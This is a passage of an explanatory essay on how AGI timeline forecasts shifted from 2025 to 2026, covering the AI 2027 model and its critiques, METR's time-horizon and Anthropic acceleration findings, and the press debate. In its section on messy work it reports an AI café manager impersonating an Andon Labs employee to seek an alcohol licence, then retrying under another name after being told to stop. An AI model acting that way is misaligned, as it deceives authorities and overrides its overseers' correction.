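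The revisions also look modest next to earlier ones. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2035 in mid-2024, and by January 2026 it had only returned to the mid-2024 date. Kokotajlo's median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by late 2020, and December 2030 was the most distant date he had given since then.

Lifland moved his AGI median to 2033 in July 2025 because of corrections to his forecasting model and METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 in August, after talking with Ryan Greenblatt about Greenblatt's own update, and to about 2030 in November because progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Later he mostly followed the new model too. A large part of the change therefore came from revisions to how these two forecasters calculated their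 dates.

### What was wrong with the first model?

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a detailed critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Titotal mainly objected to the assumption, which Lifland had given a 45% chance, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond of work would be able to do century-long tasks before the end of 2028. Titotal argued that neither data nor theory justified such a curve.

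When titotal fitted this curve and a gentler one to METR's results, both matched about equally well, so the past data could not show which was right. But by 2030 this curve gave an infinite time horizon, while the gentler one gave a horizon of a few months.

When run backwards, the model also implied that AI had made AI research progress about two-thirds faster since 2022, whereas one of the forecasters believed the gain was between 3% and 30%. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), Lifland and his colleagues blamed the discrepancy on a bug in how the code estimated AI's help to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug made the model's median date for that arrival nine months later.

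Other corrections followed, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, who each received $500. Together the changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The AI Futures Project still considers faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons plausible. Lifland now thinks the 45% probability he gave it was too low, for two reasons. First, an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate would never become infinite. Second, long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do, which would make later doublings easier.

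The argument from infinite horizons depends on measuring a task by how long it takes a person. If the horizon measured tasks' intrinsic difficulty instead, there might always be harder ones beyond the AI's reach. Even on METR's definition, the argument shows only that growth must speed up at some point. It does not show that the speed-up has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time, so titotal's objection to that curve still stands.

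Lifland and titotal also disagreed about whether to base life decisions on such a model. In titotal's view, nobody should, because it has so little theory or data behind it. Lifland replied that some decisions require a view about AGI anyway. Someone considering law school, for example, must invest heavily at the start for benefits spread over a whole career, and ignoring AGI amounts to assuming that it is far away. He thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

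This is a reasonable defence of building models, but the corrections support titotal's distrust of the models' precise dates, because the median moved by more than two years with hardly any new information about AI. Even so, a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was high enough to affect people's plans.

### How does the December 2025 model work?

The AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, on December 31, 2025. It still relies on METR's trend, but extends it based on growth in "effective compute" instead of time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation.

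The model reaches a date for the automated coder in five steps:

1. It projects the leading company's computing power and research staff. Their growth slows as chips, investment, energy and recruits become harder to find.
2. From these it calculates how quickly the company's software improves. Research requires both labour and computing power for experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last.
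3. It combines software efficiency with training compute and converts the result into a time horizon at 80% reliability. With Lifland's central settings, each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before.
4. It adds the AI's own contribution to coding back into the research labour in step 2, so progress can speed up well before AI does all the coding.
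5. It stops when the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need.

The program repeats this calculation with many combinations of values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a distribution of dates. Some values come from data, but the rest, including the horizon in the last step, are guesses.

The supply of computing power for experiments limits the feedback in step 4. After coding is automated, the model therefore focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI matches the best human researcher's taste, the company no longer needs human researchers.

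The speed of takeoff from there depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, so ten doublings took about three times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, with better taste alone, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, and ten would take 26 times as long as the first. Growth in computing power shortens these times, and in 38% of simulations better taste alone is enough to make each doubling faster than the last. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and 60% within three years.

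Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model and was glad he had. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

After seeing how far coding agents had come in a year, Kokotajlo felt that an automated coder could not be more than five years off. This intuition conflicted with the model, and he decided that it was probably wrong. He mostly followed the model but kept some weight on his intuition because it had served him well before. He was unimpressed by most claims about what current methods can't do, but he thought that the lack of continual learning and the large amount of data that models need were plausible limitations.

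As a cruder check, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. This is weak evidence because every earlier fast-growing technology industry levelled off long before that point, although AI could in principle do a much wider range of work than earlier technologies.

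### Why were the new dates later?

To compare the models, the AI Futures Project ran both with every uncertain quantity set to Lifland's median value. The old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew faster than exponentially, and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new one predicted December 2031. The project divided the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

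| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments treated as a limit on research | 1 year |
| New values for other quantities, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from correcting a mistake about how research gets harder. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the effectiveness of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the speedup shrinks over time.

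In an invented example, each doubling of a company's software efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, so the company doubles its research effort every year to keep efficiency doubling annually. AI then makes every researcher twice as productive. Under the old assumption, the company would be three years ahead of schedule after three years, and its lead would keep growing. If we account for research getting harder, the company is only about 11 months ahead after three years and never gets more than a year ahead. For its lead to keep growing, AI would have to keep making researchers more productive.

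The rest of the two-year shift came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before a superhuman coder existed. Under the old method, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder in effective compute would provide half of the coder's speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the superhuman coder would make research four times as fast, the halfway version would make it about twice as fast. The new model gives smaller speed-ups for these intermediate systems. About half of that difference came from the bug in the old code, and the other half from a less optimistic method.

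Wiblin says that accounting for research getting harder added one to two years to forecasts. The AI Futures Project's two-year figure also includes the effect of lower estimates of how much AI helps, so the increase from harder research alone is probably closer to one year than two.

The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The breakdown clearly attributes only 0.6 years of delay to new evidence, because time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. That figure leaves out the strong performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability, which was some evidence for faster progress. New information may also have contributed to the lower projections for computing power and staff.

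At most part of the revision therefore reflects a slowdown in AI progress. Most of the arguments behind it were available in April 2025, and forecasters who had already taken them into account had much less reason to change their forecasts than those who had trusted the original model. That second group had to revise their forecasts a lot, because the new model gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date.

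### How did the press overstate the change?

News coverage in January 2026 made the revision look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post compared the original story's 2027 date, which was the most likely year (the mode), with the new model's prediction when every input is set to its median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

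Forecaster B from the opening example shows why this is wrong. B's most likely year for AGI is 2027, and B's median is 2030. A reporter who compared the two dates would find a three-year delay, even though B had not changed any probabilities.

Comparing the story's 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but his own median had moved by about two and a half years since the story came out. The same kind of comparison overstates the change even more for coding. The story has a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the new model's central run has one in December 2031, nearly five years later. Lifland's personal median for coding automation moved by only about two years, although his new forecast is for a slightly easier milestone, which hides part of the change.

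The same four newspapers also attributed the results on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the site used Lifland's settings by default, and Lifland expected AGI later than Kokotajlo did. The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. implied that the forecasters had once been confident about 2027.

Careful readers could have avoided some of these mistakes. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* points out that the story's first footnote said it showed "something like our mode" and that the medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander's launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the AI Futures Project concedes that it did not make its old medians or new mode very prominent. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the story's foreword.

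### How well did *AI 2027* predict 2025?

The story also included predictions for 2025 that its authors could check. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace.

They gave each of 15 numerical predictions a pace score. For example, if the story expected a change to take six months and it took a year, the score would be 50%. They then averaged the scores within categories such as computing power and AI's help to research, and combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians.

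Combining categories lowered the result to 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not want computing power to count for almost half the grade, since they are much less sure what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it. Their reason is sensible, but the 65% is a rough summary that depends on the weighting.

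Individual results varied a great deal:

- The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, while the story had a leading company there in June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the authors had originally published, which contained an error.
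- AI's help to research received a pace score of just 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the *start* of 2025.

The low score for AI's help is therefore weak evidence that this help grew slowly during the year. It mainly shows that the story's starting estimate was too high, which METR's developer trial also supports.

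Most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were more accurate than its numbers. It described agents that could order a meal or edit a spreadsheet but struggled to attract users, and coding agents that were useful but unreliable. But it gave its leading company too large an advantage, three to nine months over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

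Other forecasters made similar errors. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, respondents expected a top SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, but the best model scored 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that overestimating benchmark scores gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. People can agree about future scores and still disagree about AGI, because they differ over how much the benchmarks reveal about it.

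Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the 65% figure to recalculate the dates of takeoff. In the story, takeoff runs from about the beginning to the end of 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months after, which is late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Progress had fallen behind the story, but adjusting the starting date for the pace they measured still put it in mid-2028, earlier than either of them expected. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

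## Why did many forecasts shorten again in 2026?

Wiblin says his January 2026 explanation of why timelines had lengthened might be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. While he was finishing it, programmers were discovering that Claude Opus 4.5, a new Anthropic model, could carry out substantial projects alone in Claude Code. In December they posted whole games and apps that it had built over 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Over the next six months, several forecasters moved their dates one to two years earlier. Some moved them again in November, after METR investigated how quickly Anthropic was improving its models.

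Steady progress can produce this kind of surprise. If any mistake ruins the result, an agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong completes a 50-step project only 36% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises that to 78%. A programmer would find that the agent had gone from a nuisance to a useful tool, even though its accuracy on single steps had risen only from 98% to 99.5%. Epoch AI's capabilities index stayed on its post-2024 trend throughout, so the new agents surprised people who thought useful agents would need continual learning more than they surprised people who had been following the index.

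### Why did METR's time horizons become unmeasurable?

By July 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and Wiblin estimated that this length was doubling every four months. He had already expected that pace, so it did not change his forecast. METR could add little to this picture because its test suite had too few longer tasks. When a model passes most of the longest tasks in the suite, a few extra successes can move its estimated horizon by many hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

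A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks on which the model's reliability varies widely. METR's rule of thumb is that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company can rerun the tasks the model sometimes completes until an attempt works, provided it can recognise a good result, but it still needs people for the tasks the model never completes.

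The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as it is on METR's suite. Redwood's earlier predictions had assumed a factor of about four. On tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, the post estimates that the horizon is only a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. The same model could therefore have a horizon of hours or weeks, depending on the work.

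### What did revenue growth show?

In the six months before Wiblin recorded his July review, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Anthropic's alone grew at a rate that would multiply it by 85, and reached an annualised $47 billion in May. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue would match the world's current GDP by early 2028, so such growth can't last long.

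Part of the acceleration in AI companies' revenue came from Anthropic's growing share of it. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $80 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $20 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The change in share can't explain all of the 2026 acceleration, because Anthropic also grew much faster than its usual rate.

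Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May, so it wasn't winning customers by selling at a loss. Customers clearly found the tools valuable, and their money helps pay for more computing power. But a firm will pay a lot for a tool that saves each engineer an hour a day, so we can't tell from revenue alone how close AI is to doing an engineer's whole job.

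### What did Anthropic report about its own research?

Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged and succeeded at about 75% of its hardest open-ended programming tasks, up from 10% nine months earlier. In September it added that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings.

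The company also tested research judgement, which matters more once coding takes little effort. It collected cases in which its researchers thought they had chosen a poor direction, and found that Claude Mythos Preview would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI proposed something better only 20% of the time. The 64% figure overstates the model's judgement because it is easier to improve on a decision already known to be bad. AI systems also judged which direction was better, although they could see how each had turned out.

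Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR's trial of coding tools had also shown that people can greatly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

Progress at first seemed to speed up with Mythos Preview, which brought about six months of progress in three on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. But over the next two months, progress seemed to return to the old rate, even though staff were using Mythos heavily in their research. Wiblin thought the model's size more likely explained the initial gain. Anthropic had trained a much larger model earlier than the trend in model size predicted, which would produce a single jump.

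In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and in September it still found no sustained doubling. The private version of the August report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

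### How well could AI do messy work?

Outside software, AI performance depended on how clearly the work was defined. OpenAI's GDPval test uses well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. The later graders were AI systems, and people might have been less generous, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

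AA-Briefcase, a newer test, covers a month of work in areas such as product management. The model must sort through thousands of untidy files and balance the wishes of different people. Fable 5 did best, but it met all of a task's requirements only about 3% of the time.

Vending-Bench 2 is a business simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as it can. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000, so the remaining gap is about sixfold, smaller than the previous year's tenfold gain. But the game rewards odd strategies, such as negotiating suppliers' prices down to almost nothing, and some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

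Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's AI manager, Mona, hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outside, using a floor plan it had made up. It impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

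The San Francisco shop's funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Its manager, a Claude model called Luna, handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to strategy. Most new cafés fail under human owners too, so these losses are weaker evidence of the models' abilities than the kinds of mistake they made. Wiblin said that, over previous years, the models had gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure". He knew of no test that could show whether AI performance on messy work was catching up with performance on tidy work or falling further behind.

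Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* has since given a partial answer, using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. The models reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

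These are the best data yet on real research work, but part of the gap comes from how METR measures, because it times people who are new to the job. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, not far from Redwood's estimate. The slow growth is harder to explain away. If it continues, forecasts that extend METR's trend are too early even for AI research, which companies most want to automate.

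### The revisions of spring and summer

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes reversed more than half of the delay each had added since *AI 2027*, at least for coding.

They changed their method in August. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned mainly to coding uplift. A tool that doesn't help has an uplift of 1, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

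months remaining = d · log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which AI can do all the coding, and d is the doubling time of u − 1. Kokotajlo's central guesses were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the same formula would give almost 33 months. The method replaces a guess about horizons with a guess about present uplift, which is easier to define, but METR had been unable to measure it well.

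The new forecasts were only slightly earlier than April's. By then the AI Futures Project had also raised its estimate of progress in 2025 and 2026 from 65% to about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The forecasters now explicitly assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, so their dates describe what is technically possible rather than what governments and companies will allow.

Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year. In January he thought fully automated AI research would begin to seem plausible in 2029 or 2030, and by July he thought this would happen in 2028. His reasons were useful agents, revenue, Anthropic's reports, the jump with Mythos, and evidence that long reasoning cost less than he had believed. He also saw the poor results on messy work as a reason for a longer timeline.

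Wiblin regarded an OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known geometry conjecture in May as ambiguous, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics and was a little surprised that it hadn't achieved more. But by late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, among a rush of other AI proofs. Mathematics is unusually easy to check, however, so even this result doesn't show how well AI would run a café.

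Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher working for the US government, was already more alarmed. He wrote in March that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends" and that no strong quantitative evidence now ruled out transformative AI arriving soon. He did not attach a probability to this.

### What did METR find inside Anthropic?

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, drawing on internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

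The main measurement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, showed that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz argues that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule out Wiblin's explanation of a single jump with Mythos followed by ordinary progress. The scores of released models alone could still fit that explanation.

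METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

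The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, arguing that revealing what drove the speed-up could help other companies go faster.

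The published measurement also has weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain.

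Together these points make a real acceleration likely, but its size and cause remain uncertain. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress within 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

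### How did forecasters respond in November?

Five days after METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. A company would do better with such AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher earliest, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group's estimates of the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 were between 35% and 65%.

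Their starting point was that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. They calculate that a speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The two speed-ups are not directly comparable, because the scenario's apply only to algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 times as fast.

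Several simple extrapolations gave similar dates:

| What the forecast extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

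They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up matched METR's estimate for November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the median date was later, because this removed runs in which AI's help was growing even faster.

Most of these methods depend on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears. The filtered model also keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate, which assumes that the estimate is right and that the model remains reliable in circumstances to which it had given a very low probability. Before METR's report, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

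The date also depends heavily on which value in METR's range is correct. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, and AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a result at the low end of METR's range would have given him little reason to change his forecast.

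In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He welcomes the shorter timelines but warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also reports that Christiano now goes much further than he did in March and thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months.

Company leaders and investors had begun to name earlier dates before METR's report. Demis Hassabis told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away, but in October 2026 he said it was two to three years away (Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) points out that accounts of his earlier forecasts differ. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual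 *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to grade the prediction fairly.

### Who still expected AGI later?

In July, Toby Ord's median forecast was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and at least doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. He argued that each time AI masters a benchmark, people discover another ability that the benchmark left out, and that nobody knows how many more of these abilities remain. He also argued that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to messy work, since an AI can't run 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn how to run a profitable one.

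Ord spoke four months before METR's report, which is relevant to only part of his argument. A doubling of progress on well-specified tasks makes an early date more likely, but it doesn't show how many other abilities AI still lacks. Ord also said he could not rule out an early date, even one nine months away.

In a survey from April 20 to May 11, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave an even later median date for AGI of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. According to Lee, the survey's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This definition requires far more than automating AI research, so a company could have a superhuman AI researcher years before any AI met it, particularly if AI's skill at messy work lags behind its other skills.

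The public forecasts on Metaculus fell in between. In late July, the site's median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a much easier milestone, and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second date was about a year earlier than it had been in January.

Recent results give some reason to discount the most distant AGI dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it would have been sensible to expect it in six to 18 months. He found that his own March 2025 forecasts were too slow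 as well. But these results cover only short-range predictions, and a forecaster who underestimated 18 months of progress could still be right that the last abilities AI needs will take decades.

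## Did the later dates weaken the case for AI safety policy?

Officials and critics spent months citing slower progress as a reason to distrust warnings about AI, before forecasters began moving their dates earlier again in 2026. On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)). "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly term for someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

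Such statements suggest that missed expectations gave opponents of AI regulation a useful argument. There is much less evidence that they changed policy.

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints Sacks's full post, which is mostly about takeoff, with little on dates. He said the doomers had expected the leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals "in the dust". Instead, he wrote, five American companies kept overtaking one another, their models were developing different strengths, and the models still needed people to set their goals and check their work. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on the blog, although he was pleased with GPT-5.

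Sacks was right that the race was closer than *AI 2027* had predicted. But in the scenario, AI research did not become explosive until 2027, so close competition in August 2025 could not rule that out. Krishnan was also premature in saying "proven wrong", since even the earliest of the well-known dates was more than a year away.

### The "crying wolf" argument

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus responded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the country had built its AI policy around an idea that "was never grounded in a sound analysis of AI". He reported that Krishnan had also noticed the revision and was angry at having believed the original forecast. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus warned of "a boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does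 arrive".

The fear is that a vivid early date gets attention that "some time in the next few decades" would not, but people stop trusting the forecasters when the date passes and nothing happens. If the danger is real, it is greater by then, and a second warning has less effect than a first warning without a date would have had.

People sympathetic to AI safety had a related worry. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* compares the moving AGI dates to Elon Musk's missed deadlines. The post is addressed to effective altruists, whose movement has supported much AI safety work. It accepts that any single postponement may be reasonable, but raises the question of when a series of them becomes the same mistake repeated. It recommends treating each delay as a reason to re-examine the whole argument.

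One way to test this comparison is to see whether the expected wait gets shorter. If someone always says AGI is five years away, the date moves back by a year every year. Kokotajlo's date was about 2030 in late 2020 and December 2030 in January 2026, so the wait had roughly halved, although the two milestones differ slightly. During 2025 alone, however, his date moved back by more than three years, so someone who began following him that January would have had good reason to be suspicious.

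### How much trust should a missed date cost?

The loss of trust should depend on how much probability the forecaster put on the date. Suppose a reader starts out trusting a forecaster and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic gives AGI only a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive, Bayes' rule gives the share of the reader's trust that the forecaster should keep:

(1 − f) / [(1 − f) + 0.98]

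Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to AGI by the end of 2027. The second and third rows use forecasters A and B from the opening example.

| Forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 | Trust the forecaster keeps if it doesn't arrive |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 37% (forecaster A) | 39% |
| 24% (forecaster B) | 44% |

A forecaster who was nearly certain of the year should lose almost all credibility, while one who was unsure should lose only a little. *AI 2027* was much closer to the second case, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, had never been confident of the year.

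But many people knew only the title, and anyone who read it as a firm prediction would apply the table's first row. Even careful introductions focused on the year. On the New York Times podcast Interesting Times, Ross Douthat told listeners that Kokotajlo's forecast suggested "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. The word "may" was accurate, but listeners heard no other date.

Some advocates also spoke as if there were very little time. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article from August 21, 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, said they had "run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. The critics were therefore right that some advocates claimed the danger was imminent, but they often attributed this claim to people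 who had never made it.

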